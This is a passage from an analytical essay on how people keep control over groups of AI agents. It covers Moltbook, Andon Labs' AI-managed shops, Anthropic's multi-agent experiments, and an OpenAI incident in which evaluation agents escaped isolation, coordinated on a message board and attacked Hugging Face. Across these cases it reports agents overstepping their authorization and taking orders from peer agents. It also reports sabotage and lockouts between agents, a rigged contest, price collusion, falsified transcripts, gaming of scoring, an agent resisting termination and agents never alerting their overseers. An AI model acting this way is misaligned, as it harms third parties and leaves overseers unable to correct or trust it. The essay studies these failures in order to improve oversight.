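The method could not classify most agents because they had posted too rarely. For the others, it assumes that uneven timing is a sign of a person. *Autoreflection* (2026) agrees that perfectly regular posting, day and night for a week, shows automation, but it lists several reasons why an agent might post irregularly with nobody prompting it. Another user may mention the agent, the site may make it retry a request, its owner's laptop may shut down, or the agent may check the site and decide not to post.

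Suppose an agent checks in every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time. The CoV of the intervals between its posts is √(1 − *p*), which is below 0.5 only if *p* is above 0.75. An agent that doesn't post at more than a quarter of its check-ins will therefore usually fall outside the autonomous category, even without any human involvement.

Random skipping alone doesn't push the expected CoV above 1, but a long interruption can. The security breach took Moltbook offline in the middle of Li's data, for 44 hours by Li's account. An agent that otherwise posted exactly every four hours might have twenty gaps of four hours and one of 44, for a CoV of over 1.4. Li describes removing only gaps shorter than one second. Unless Li also removed the outage, some of the most regular agents on the site would count as human-influenced.

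Li regards the outage as the main evidence that the method works. Moltbook had reset every API key, and in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li infers that human-operated agents came back first. But all agents needed their owners to reconnect them after the reset, so a quick return is a sign of an attentive owner and only weak evidence of who wrote the posts. Elsewhere, Li gives the opposite account, attributing a high share of regular posters between 3 and 6 February to heartbeat-driven agents resuming before human operators did. The paper also gives the length of the outage as 44 hours, but its start and end times are about 68 hours apart.

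Li found no significant association between irregular timing and either posting things like advertising or the kind of owner an agent had, so neither signal supported the timing results. Li interprets this to mean that timing, content and ownership capture different aspects of human involvement. That may be true, but the result would be the same if timing had little to do with human involvement. Li acknowledges having no set of agents known to be human-directed on which to test the method.

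Regular timing is also ambiguous. An owner can write "praise my cryptocurrency in every post" into a configuration file once and let the heartbeat prompt the agent from then on. Judged by its timing, this agent is autonomous, but it does exactly what its owner wants. The owner has set its terms in advance, much as Baum and colleagues recommend, though for a worse purpose.

### Absent owners and hidden operators

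Suppose a student claims an agent, runs it on a rented server and forgets about it, while it goes on posting every four hours. A cryptocurrency promoter claims another agent and uses its API key to publish posts that he writes himself. Both ownership records contain an agent's name, an X account and a claim. Anyone who relies on them will wrongly think that the student is supervising her agent and that an AI is writing the promoter's posts. There is less human control than the record suggests in the student's case, and more in the promoter's.

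It is hard to say how many owners resembled the student. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* reports that many owners never configured or activated their agents, but those agents never posted. Of the 629 agents that Li classed as autonomous in the first part of the study, 474 posted nothing in the second part, and Li suspects that they were experiments their owners had abandoned. An agent that keeps posting after its owner loses interest is much harder to identify than one that goes quiet, because its posts can look just like those of an agent whose owner reads everything and sees nothing to correct.

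There is better evidence of people like the promoter. Li found four accounts that wrote 131,399 comments, nearly a third of all comments collected in the first part of the study. Almost all of these comments appeared on 5 February. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between them was 12 seconds. Li attributes all four accounts to one human operator with a script, although their comments were more varied than one would expect from such a setup.

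Li also traced six themes that had made headlines, including AI consciousness, the crustacean religion and hostility to humans, to the agents that first raised them. Li could classify only four of these six agents, and none of the four had clearly regular timing. This is weak evidence, because only 15.3% of all classified agents were regular, so four picked at random would include no regular agent about half the time. Li rates the evidence on one of the other two themes, a secret language for agents, as mixed, partly because talk of it fell less after the outage than talk of the other five.

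*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) used more data, covering 175,036 agents over 61 days, but still could not determine whether any given agent was autonomous, human-directed or human-operated.

### Verification before and after the sale to Meta

In February, Moltbook added a test to keep people from posting. An account had to solve a lobster-themed maths puzzle in scrambled text, within a time limit better suited to a language model than a person. People could get around the test with a script that sent the puzzle to an AI model. *When Agents Talk* describes people who bypassed the site's agent verification to run large spam campaigns. Even a test that only an AI model could pass would show only that a model had taken part, because a person could have a model solve the puzzle and then post their own text.

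Meta bought Moltbook in March. In an internal post quoted by Gizmodo, Meta's Vishal Shah described the site as a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". The claim tweet linked an agent to an X account but gave the owner no way to restrain the agent, although "tethered" implies one.

The terms of service changed within days of the announcement. The January version had made agents "responsible for the content they post" and their owners responsible for monitoring and managing them. AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules* reports that the new version made users "solely responsible" for their agents' actions, "whether they act autonomously or otherwise". The promoter could no longer blame his agent for the posts, whoever wrote them. The student became responsible for everything her agent did, though she was no better able to supervise it.

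Other changes did more about absent owners. Moltbook reportedly cancelled all API keys again and let agents back only after a person had accepted the new terms and completed a human verification. An agent whose owner had forgotten it would have stayed offline. But this kind of check shows only that a person was involved on the day it took place. The student could reconnect her agent and forget it again the next week. Under a later copy of the registration instructions on ClawHub, owners also verify an email address so they can log in and manage the account.

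Meta had said existing customers could keep using Moltbook temporarily, according to The Decoder, but the site was still running late in the year. In June its home page listed 206,839 "human-verified" agents among 2,895,874 registered ones, so about 93% had no verified owner. Most of those accounts have probably never posted. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) found only about 185,000 active agents across more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

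## AI managers placed between people and worker agents

Moltbook had no intermediary between an owner and an agent. A company that runs several agents may prefer to have one of them manage the rest, so that its staff deal only with that agent. The best-documented attempt is a small shop in the San Francisco office of the AI company Anthropic. In 2025, an agent called Claudius, which runs on Anthropic's language model Claude, began selling snacks and special orders to staff there. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, built the software and stocked the shelves.

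At first Claudius worked alone and lost money, partly because staff kept talking it into discounts and free goods. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview with the founders of Andon Labs, Lukas Petersson explains that a helpful assistant tends to say yes to requests for free things. Andon Labs therefore added a second agent as CEO, named Seymour Cash, to manage Claudius, with forceful instructions to put profit first.

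In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the CEO agent set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in a shared Slack channel. The CEO agent checked how generous Claudius was to customers, and announced in one message that all financial decisions needed its approval and that no item could sell at a margin below 50%. Claudius also faced an approval gate, a point at which work stops until a person agrees to the next action. It could not pay suppliers itself, so it had to ask a human before each purchase.

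### How the CEO agent used its veto

After the CEO agent arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But the CEO agent approved roughly 89% of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, though it refused more than a hundred. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Both cost the shop the full price of an item, whereas a discount costs only part of it.

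Some invented figures show how this can cancel out. Suppose a shop gives 100 discounts of $3 and 20 refunds of $15 in a month, which costs it $600. If discounts fall by 80% and refunds triple, the monthly cost rises to $960. An owner who tracked only the discounts would think the new manager was a success.

An approval rate of 89% doesn't prove that a manager is lax, since subordinates may withhold proposals they expect to be rejected, as Aghion and Tirole noted. But Axel Backlund, Andon Labs' other founder, recalls that the CEO agent was strict about margins only at first. Claudius would answer that a particular customer was in a difficult situation, the CEO agent would agree to an exception, and after enough back and forth the two would hold the same view. The CEO agent had formal authority over these decisions but based them on Claudius's account of the customer.

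The shop started to make money, though Anthropic suspects this may have happened despite the CEO agent. Claudius had also received newer models, better instructions and an inventory system that always displayed what each item had cost, and staff were getting tired of haggling. Because these changes overlapped, even the fall in discounts may be due less to the CEO agent than it appears from the timing.

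### The same model in both jobs

Anthropic's diagnosis is that the CEO agent shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model. For example, an engineer proposed a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither agent saw a problem, and the CEO agent called the idea brilliant and drafted terms for 400 pounds. Another staff member then told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts.

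The two agents also sometimes chatted all night, and their business updates drifted into messages about "eternal transcendence". Petersson hypothesizes that hours of conversation fill the context (the text a model can take into account at one time) with the agents' own messages, so the instruction to be a ruthless CEO has less influence and both agents fall back into the helpful manner they learned in training. If Anthropic's diagnosis fully explains the problem, a manager built on a different model should do better. If Petersson is right, two different models might still talk each other into agreement, because developers train nearly all models to be helpful.

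Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a set of experiments from August, gives more evidence of how alike such agents are. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their copy of a project the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half built one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects hit similar failures even though they could have warned each other. Agents with opposing interests also acted alike. Three to eight agents played competing sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and without one they still matched each other's prices to the penny.

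Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. A manager and a worker already have different histories, so they won't necessarily make all the same mistakes, but in the shop that difference was evidently not enough.

Two other changes helped more than the CEO agent. One was a procedure that required Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. This made its prices higher and its waiting times longer, but more realistic. The other was a separate agent, Clothius, which took over custom merchandise and left Claudius to sell food and drink. Many of Clothius's products made a decent profit.

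The procedure probably worked better because it brought in outside information, such as a supplier's website, that could contradict Claudius's assumptions. A second copy of the same model mostly reaches the same conclusions unless it gets different information or a different question.

### The elected CEO

Andon Labs let Claudius hold a staff vote on a name for the CEO agent. According to Petersson, one voter persuaded Claudius that every Apple employee backed his suggestion, and it received 164,000 votes. Another voter claimed, without evidence, to speak for an entire part of Anthropic. Claudius then lost track of what the vote was about and announced that a staff member had been elected the actual CEO of the business. Anthropic recounts that the project's overseers had to take control back and give it to the CEO agent, Seymour Cash. Petersson recalls that the human CEO resigned the next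 day.

Claudius was allowed to collect votes on a name but not to appoint its own superior. Yet in a system like this, the link between a worker and its manager depends partly on what the worker's context says about whom to obey. Anyone who can change that belief can redirect the agent, even from outside the reporting chain. Wall Street Journal reporters, whom Anthropic invited to test Claudius, went further than the voters. They manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

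The overseers could reverse the election because they ran the software. They could rewrite Claudius's instructions or replace either agent, regardless of who Claudius thought was in charge. They also noticed the problem quickly, since it unfolded over hundreds of messages in a Slack thread that everybody could read. The title of CEO gave very little real authority to either Seymour Cash or the elected human.

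### Giving one agent the title in a larger group

In August, Anthropic tested different ways of organizing groups of 10 to 80 agents. Each group had twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Anthropic told some groups only to form teams and gave others set roles such as programming or play-testing. In the remaining groups, one agent had the title of CEO and the others had to take assignments from it.

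These instructions made little difference. All the games were bad, with baffling controls and a pace no human could follow. The choice of model mattered more. Groups of 80 agents running two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed 876 and 980 sets of changes to the shared code but merged only a small fraction. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents edited the same files as each other and still got their changes accepted.

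This is modest evidence against AI managers, because if every game is terrible, a good manager's effect would be hard to see. But it is consistent with what happened in the shop. Making an agent the CEO adds reporting lines without giving that agent any knowledge or skill that the others lack.

A narrower supervisory role has worked in at least one setting. Anthropic had 45 agents running Mythos Preview search 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. The agents shared ideas on a forum, and a separate agent decided whether each finding was new and valid. They found 266 flaws. Agents searching independently found 21 with about a quarter of the computation, and the two methods were about equally efficient on the core code that both searched. The agent judging the findings had a specific question to answer about each one, and one agent's mistake didn't spoil another's work.

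### Facts that only one agent knows

A manager is supposed to collect what its workers know. Anthropic tested something close to this with groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts shared by all four agents favored the worse option, but individual agents also had facts of their own that should have settled the choice in favor of the better one. For example, all four might know that the first candidate has more experience, while only one knows that he made up his last job. The agents discussed the choice and voted.

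Psychologists call this a hidden profile task. Human groups often fail it because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows. Anthropic ran 400 episodes with each model:

| Who decided | How often the better option won |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the facts | nearly 100% |
| Four agents on Mythos 5 | about 85% |
| Four agents on another model | 17% to 36%, depending on the model |
| Four voters tossing coins | 31% |

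The last row is calculated and shows the win rate expected by chance. If a win takes at least three of the four votes, coin tosses would produce a win in 5 of 16 cases. Most models therefore did about as well as chance, or worse.

The agents could judge the evidence, since a single agent with all of it almost always chose correctly, but they failed to pool it. An agent may fail to mention its fact, or mention it and then give way when the others have already agreed. If the group reports only its vote, the person above it will see a clear majority for the wrong candidate and have no reason to ask further.

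### Three agents with three sets of instructions

Anthropic also gave contradictory jobs to three agents running the same model. Each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, on a shared machine, and none knew about the others at first. With every model Anthropic tested, the agents soon treated each other as deliberately obstructive. They sabotaged each other's work, disguised what they were doing and tried to lock each other out of the machine.

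Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent forcing the others out or didn't end at all. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though in some of these one agent first locked the others out, then let them back in. In many of the successful runs, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in.

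A reporting chain for every agent would not have prevented this conflict, because each agent was following its instructions. The three instructions were incompatible, and no agent had all of them. A manager agent that had assigned the tasks might have noticed the contradiction before work began, which is a fair argument for having one.

A truce also doesn't necessarily put people back in charge. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents proposed and held a performance contest between the three versions. In one run, the losers handed the code over to the winner, abandoning what their users had asked for. The winner had shaped the test in its own favour by looking for measures that would appear neutral but favour its language. This was much better than sabotage, but the agents had still settled a question that belonged to their users.

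### Why a chain depends on honest and complete summaries

Before a problem can reach the person at the top, the worker has to notice and mention it, and the manager has to accept the worker's report and pass it on. A manager that honestly reports everything it considers important will still leave the problem out if it shares the worker's blind spot. For example, a summary of the onion contract written before the staff member stepped in would have described a promising new deal.

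Some mistakes in a summary are easy to catch with simple arithmetic. One of the CEO agent's messages gave a revenue target of $15,000, current revenue of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, but the gap was actually $12,350.80. Omissions and false statements about the world are much harder to catch, because the reader has to check the underlying records that the summary was supposed to save her from reading. For example, the magazine Fortune had an Andon Labs agent called Vendo buy supplies for a conference in June 2026. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Vendo lost track of several orders and noted items as procured when they weren't. A manager relying on those notes would have passed the mistake upwards in good faith.

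Andon Labs has the full records of its agents, but its staff can't read everything. Backlund says they skim the records, occasionally have models go through them, and are probably missing some things. The agents talk to each other in Slack, which helps because a person can drop in on a conversation. Each extra layer of managers would add another summary, and therefore more of the control loss Williamson described.

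Overlapping reports make it easier for a manager to detect false ones. In another of the August experiments, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted sources. One source lied at a fixed rate, and nobody had told the agent that any of them might be unreliable. Because the reports overlapped, a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. As the lying increased, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

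Orchestrators usually divide work so that it doesn't overlap. In the refund example, no two sub-agents handle the same request, so if one sub-agent's report is false, the others' reports don't contradict it. The company could send one request in twenty to a second sub-agent as a check. That would increase the work by 5% and expose some errors, but not those that both sub-agents make.

Making a manager agent more suspicious of any worker that disagrees with the rest helps it ignore dishonest workers, but also makes it more likely to dismiss a lone worker that is right, such as the only one to report that a job candidate made up his job. Anthropic notes that adjusting a single level of trust fixes one failure but makes the other worse.

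### How much newer models improve matters

Mythos 5 did far better than older models at sharing facts, spotting a liar and ending conflicts. Its success rate on the hidden profile task was 85%, but spreading the facts over four agents still led to wrong decisions in about 15% of cases, which a single agent with all the facts would have got right. The experiments measured the agents' decisions but not what a person above them would have learned. Anthropic concludes that good coordination doesn't emerge naturally from greater intelligence or from aligning each agent individually.

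The shop has improved as well. Backlund said in the podcast that with the latest Sonnet model, the CEO agent handled new projects, such as a mystery box, and Claudius dealt with everyday requests. Claudius had become less likely to quote prices that were too low, so it had less need of a strict boss. The improvement was more in the worker and the division of labour than in supervision. The CEO agent recently told Claudius not to buy an item because it would buy it itself, but Claudius had already started the checkout and didn't read the message until it had placed the order. The CEO agent complained that this was the third time Claudius hadn't followed its orders. Even a manager that works at machine speed can intervene too late if its worker reads messages only between actions.

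Newer agents may also be harder to fool. Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead that presented a journalist's request as official. It also refused when a member of Fortune's staff asked it to terminate itself and hand control back to a human. Both refusals could be correct, since an agent shouldn't obey everyone who writes to it. But anyone with the authority to shut it down needs a way to do so that doesn't depend on convincing it.

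### Andon Labs' later businesses

By June 2026 Andon Labs was using AI managers in larger businesses. Lichtenberg describes a lead agent that acts as CEO, sub-agents that handle procurement, customer communications and logistics, and "zero human decision-makers". Petersson said he didn't think humans could do much better with the original vending business.

In practice, people still made some of the decisions. Luna, the agent that manages a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market, wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and for months Luna only issued warnings and arranged training. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs eventually told Luna to look up its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, but people at the company had the final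 say. They reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs formally employs everyone who works at the shop.

Lost records are also a problem at the company's café in Stockholm, where the manager is Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini model. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu uses. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs explains that Mona forgets past orders once they drop out of its context (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). If asked what it had bought, such a manager could leave out purchases without intending to deceive, so the suppliers' invoices would be a better source.

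Neither business was profitable by late November. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days and that the cost of running the model often matches or exceeds the day's revenue. The losses are only weak evidence about control, since a café can lose money even when its manager follows every instruction.

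Andon Labs opened a waiting list in November for Pion, a platform that would let other companies hand businesses over to its agents (유, 2026, *AI로 카페·마켓 굴려본 안돈 랩스, '파이온' 대기자 모집*). Owners follow progress and set the general direction through a managing agent called Andonos, so they don't have to deal with each working agent. 유 also reports that Andon Labs still needs better automatic monitoring to catch mistakes and risky behaviour, and that its agents have colluded and deceived in simulated markets. The company's Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage". Unless an owner on Pion can open the working agents' records and stop them without going through Andonos, she will be in much the same position as the head of support with her daily email.

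## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: a chain of command nobody assigned

Andon Labs chose which of its agents would manage the others, but nobody at OpenAI chose the managers that emerged among its agents in July 2026. Although OpenAI had set them to work separately, the agents began exchanging advice on an unsanctioned message board, then took assignments from one another, and eventually broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

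*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI released its own technical report on the same day in August. A shorter companion piece, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), quotes more of the agents' reasoning.

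### One task and one superior each

To test how well its models could hack, OpenAI used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. From 7 July, staff launched tens of thousands of agents, each with a single task and its own isolated virtual computer. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its safeguards switched off.

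The formal chain of command was as simple as Moltbook's. Each agent answered directly to the people who had launched it and had no formal connection to any other agent. Its instructions covered the program named in its task and, as the San Francisco broadcaster KQED points out, did not extend to other companies' servers.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other came from those 198. Stuck agents looked for other ways to pass. They got around their isolation, first to leave each other messages and later to reach the internet.

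The main message board started on the evening of 8 July, when an agent that had concluded its task was unsolvable posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

### Who gave the assignments

About ten hours after the board started, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget, so it could run for longer. The other agents usually called it PHASEONE. The founder sent it a file of notes and left the research to it. PHASEONE noticed that many of the other agents were duplicating each other's work and began telling them what to do.

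Wijk and colleagues estimate that PHASEONE sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, with its share falling from around 20% to 5% as other coordinators emerged. Agents that accepted an assignment often split it up and passed parts on. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with PHASEONE. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%, but even 17% would be some 200 agents.

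PHASEONE had no formal authority over the other agents. No person had appointed it, and it couldn't dismiss an agent that ignored it. But it had good notes and plenty of time, which was enough to give it what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. OpenAI's staff kept the right to overrule any of its decisions but didn't know it was making them. Connectivity held throughout, since each agent still had its link to the people who had launched it.

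Some agents obeyed requests to join experiments that would probably ruin their chances of passing their own tasks. PHASEONE had put several agents in charge of recruiting volunteers for these experiments. One recruit had most of its budget left and hesitated, but agreed after others told it to sacrifice its run. Another promised to take part, reasoning "We should obey collective", then tried to delay the experiment by two hours. It appears to have gone through with it after another agent pressed it to keep its word.

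This obedience may have come from training. OpenAI trains its models to delegate to other agents and cooperate with them through an official tool, and believes this habit carried over to the message board. OpenAI also found that agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. For example, one agent stopped before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its user had not asked for that. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and carried on, although the sender had no more right to authorise the attack than it did.

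The agents also developed rules for working together. They could post HOLD to make others wait or VETO to block a plan, and shared files had owners. These rules sometimes worked well. When one file's owner went missing, a teammate looked up what others had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file only after nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. But another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes of a riskier plan and treated silence as consent. Few agents could have read the proposal in that time, so the agent was notifying the others of its plan rather than getting their approval.

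Anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July one agent accidentally gave an order under another's name. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. Nineteen of them published keys and signed 429 messages that day. A valid signature showed that a message came from the same agent as earlier ones with that key, but not that the agent had any right to give orders. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

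### How the attack spread

PHASEONE did not order the attack, and the transcripts don't show any other single agent ordering it. On 9 July the board's founder asked whether anyone had login details for Hugging Face, which it thought might hold useful data. An agent called 38148c, probably acting on an assignment from yet another agent, found some that people had left exposed online. Early on 11 July it worked out how to get data out of Hugging Face's servers. Another agent reproduced the method and posted its version on the board, and hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join in. That afternoon an agent called JAN183411 got further into the servers and became one of several coordinators who assigned others to parts of the attack. PHASEONE sent a few assignments too, but seems to have lost interest when they produced nothing.

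Of 533 agents active on the board at this point, over 90% joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues counted only agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some of those that joined may have taken part only briefly. These agents were not typical. Most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched never used the board, and most of those that did were already looking for ways to cheat.

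Orders explain less of this than the talk of coordinators might suggest. An AI model tagged the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, with more than one tag allowed for each:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' attempts | 89 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
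| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the tags in detail. If the tags are roughly right, about three quarters of these agents joined without an assignment. The agents ran on the same one or two models, mostly had the same problem, and had all read the same exciting post. Anthropic's agents also acted alike without a manager when they independently gave their projects the same name.

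Removing the coordinators might therefore not have prevented the attack. A rough test of this came at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large fraction of the agents stopped at once. By early that morning, all eleven of the attack's most important coordinators were gone. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an external process killed these agents, but don't know which one. Activity fell sharply, but the attack continued until Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. It's hard to tell how much the coordinators mattered, because many ordinary agents stopped at the same time and the attack had produced little that helped with the scoring.

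In fact, nothing the agents might have found at Hugging Face would have raised their scores, because they believed that OpenAI's scoring was stricter than it was. Nobody on the board or reading it knew this.

### Refusals that never reached a person

The agents generally understood that they were exceeding their instructions. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Wijk and colleagues found no agent that considered the attack part of its task. One decided to continue anyway because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

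A few agents held back. One concluded that another's activity was malicious and stayed out. Another kept using Hugging Face credentials it had no right to, but would not restart or delete the company's machines. OpenAI quotes others that called the attack clearly unethical and withdrew. Agents could also be strict about minor matters. One asked the board for consent to send a polite email to the owner of a private dataset, and another vetoed this as social engineering. The agent that vetoed it went by the same name as the one that had found the login details.

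None of these objections reached OpenAI's staff. Wijk and colleagues searched all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting a person to what the others were doing, but none that did so. The search relied on an AI model, so it may have missed some. One of these agents decided that reporting wasn't its task. Another wondered whether it could notify anyone and concluded, "No user." An agent that saw a private key in some logs called for urgent containment, but it posted the call on the message board that the attackers were using.

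An agent that quietly refused reduced the number of attackers by one, but a message to the right person might have stopped all 700. On paper, each agent had a direct link to OpenAI's staff, but in practice the link was used only to give the agent a task at the start and return a result at the end. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and then asking for clarification or stopping safely, though asking will help only if somebody is there to answer.

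### What OpenAI's staff knew and when

Staff had several chances to intervene, according to OpenAI's technical report:

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used an earlier message board and reached the internet during training | An internal team saw an agent doing both |
| 26–27 June | Took over an internal service during an ExploitGym run | Responders traced an alert to the run and its message board; on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
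| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the takeover, rebuilt the service, which erased the board, and restarted the evaluations |
| 8–13 July | Started a new board and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 19 July | Broke into OpenAI's own research systems | An alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | – | Responders connected the activity to the attack on Hugging Face |

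The agents first got data out of Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July. The alert came more than eight days later, and responders began stopping runs five and a half hours after that. Detection therefore accounted for nearly all of the delay. But the alert was about a different break-in, and Hugging Face had ended the attack on its own servers six days earlier.

OpenAI could have noticed the problem sooner. It had AI models monitoring the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents and of many agents in training, but it did not use these monitors on the evaluations involved in the incident. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate probably overstates how well the monitors work, because OpenAI has since used the incident to improve them.

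The earlier entries in the table show other problems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. A team saw agents using a message board in May, and responders saw the same in June, but the leaders who dealt with the failed service on 5 July either didn't know about the board or didn't grasp its importance. They fixed a security flaw, erased the board as a side effect, and let the evaluations resume. Like Anthropic's groups of four agents, the company had the relevant facts but hadn't brought them together for the people making the decision.

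On 27 June, by contrast, the responders had seen what the agents were doing and had the time and means to intervene by asking for the run to stop. But they did not know enough about what the agents could do to see why they should.

OpenAI has since begun to expect responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, somebody would have had to justify letting the June run continue. The company is also clarifying who may stop a run or approve a restart, and building tools to halt all evaluations of a given type at once. In July, stopping everything was slow even after staff had decided to do it. OpenAI had reports by the 23rd that all work with that family of models had stopped, but it found another version still in use and shut it down on the 29th.

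### An inquiry that relied on agents

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt also had trouble supervising at this scale. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If each had contained only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person would have needed more than thirty years to read them all full-time.

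The investigators gave the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often managed trees of sub-agents, used about $400,000 in computing credits, and produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked what they could, but excerpts were hard to interpret without context, and the agents' reports often did not highlight the most important findings. The investigators acknowledge that they "had to defer to these agents to a substantial extent in practice".

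Some of the agents' mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One attacker had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent label, and the analysis agent that described this did not make the deception clear. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, so the investigators may have had the same problem as Anthropic's shop, where the manager shared its worker's blind spots. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

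They were still much better off than the head of support with her daily email, because they had the underlying records and could check some results against outside facts. Their estimates of when 20 actions happened were within a few minutes of the exact times OpenAI gave them. They also had an agent trace 100 random messages to their authors, and it succeeded for 99. No such test exists for whether an agent meant to deceive people, so the counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the report's descriptions of motives and reasoning.

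More data also changed the findings considerably. The transcripts available for the second draft covered about 30% of the relevant activity. On their third visit, the investigators had a nearly complete set and discovered that agents had falsified entries in at least 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they found were small tests, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to find.

OpenAI also decided what the inquiry could cover. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. Almost all the data came from those days, although the agreed dates went back to 26 June. The scope excluded how the behaviour had developed in training, the later break-in at OpenAI, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its response. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public, though the investigators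 say that no unmarked redaction mattered to their conclusions. They took no payment apart from the computing credits. They also admit that they worried their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry influenced some of their drafting decisions.

The inquiry is therefore good evidence of how the agents dealt with one another, but it did not examine what people at OpenAI knew. The dates in the table above come from the company's own account.

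### California's suit

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says the agents took actions "that no human directed". The transcripts support that claim, but California argues that the company should still be held responsible for the attack. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards, and that it deceived the public about safety. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices at issue.

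The nuisance claim concerns OpenAI's decision to run such agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public", in the words of the complaint quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It doesn't depend on anyone at the company having ordered the attack or known about it. Whatever the courts decide, it is sensible to hold the company responsible for that decision. An engineer on call on 11 July could not have stopped an attack that no alert had revealed, and blaming her would make her a moral crumple zone. The company, however, could have run its monitors on the evaluations, or kept the evaluations paused after 5 July until it understood what the agents had been doing.

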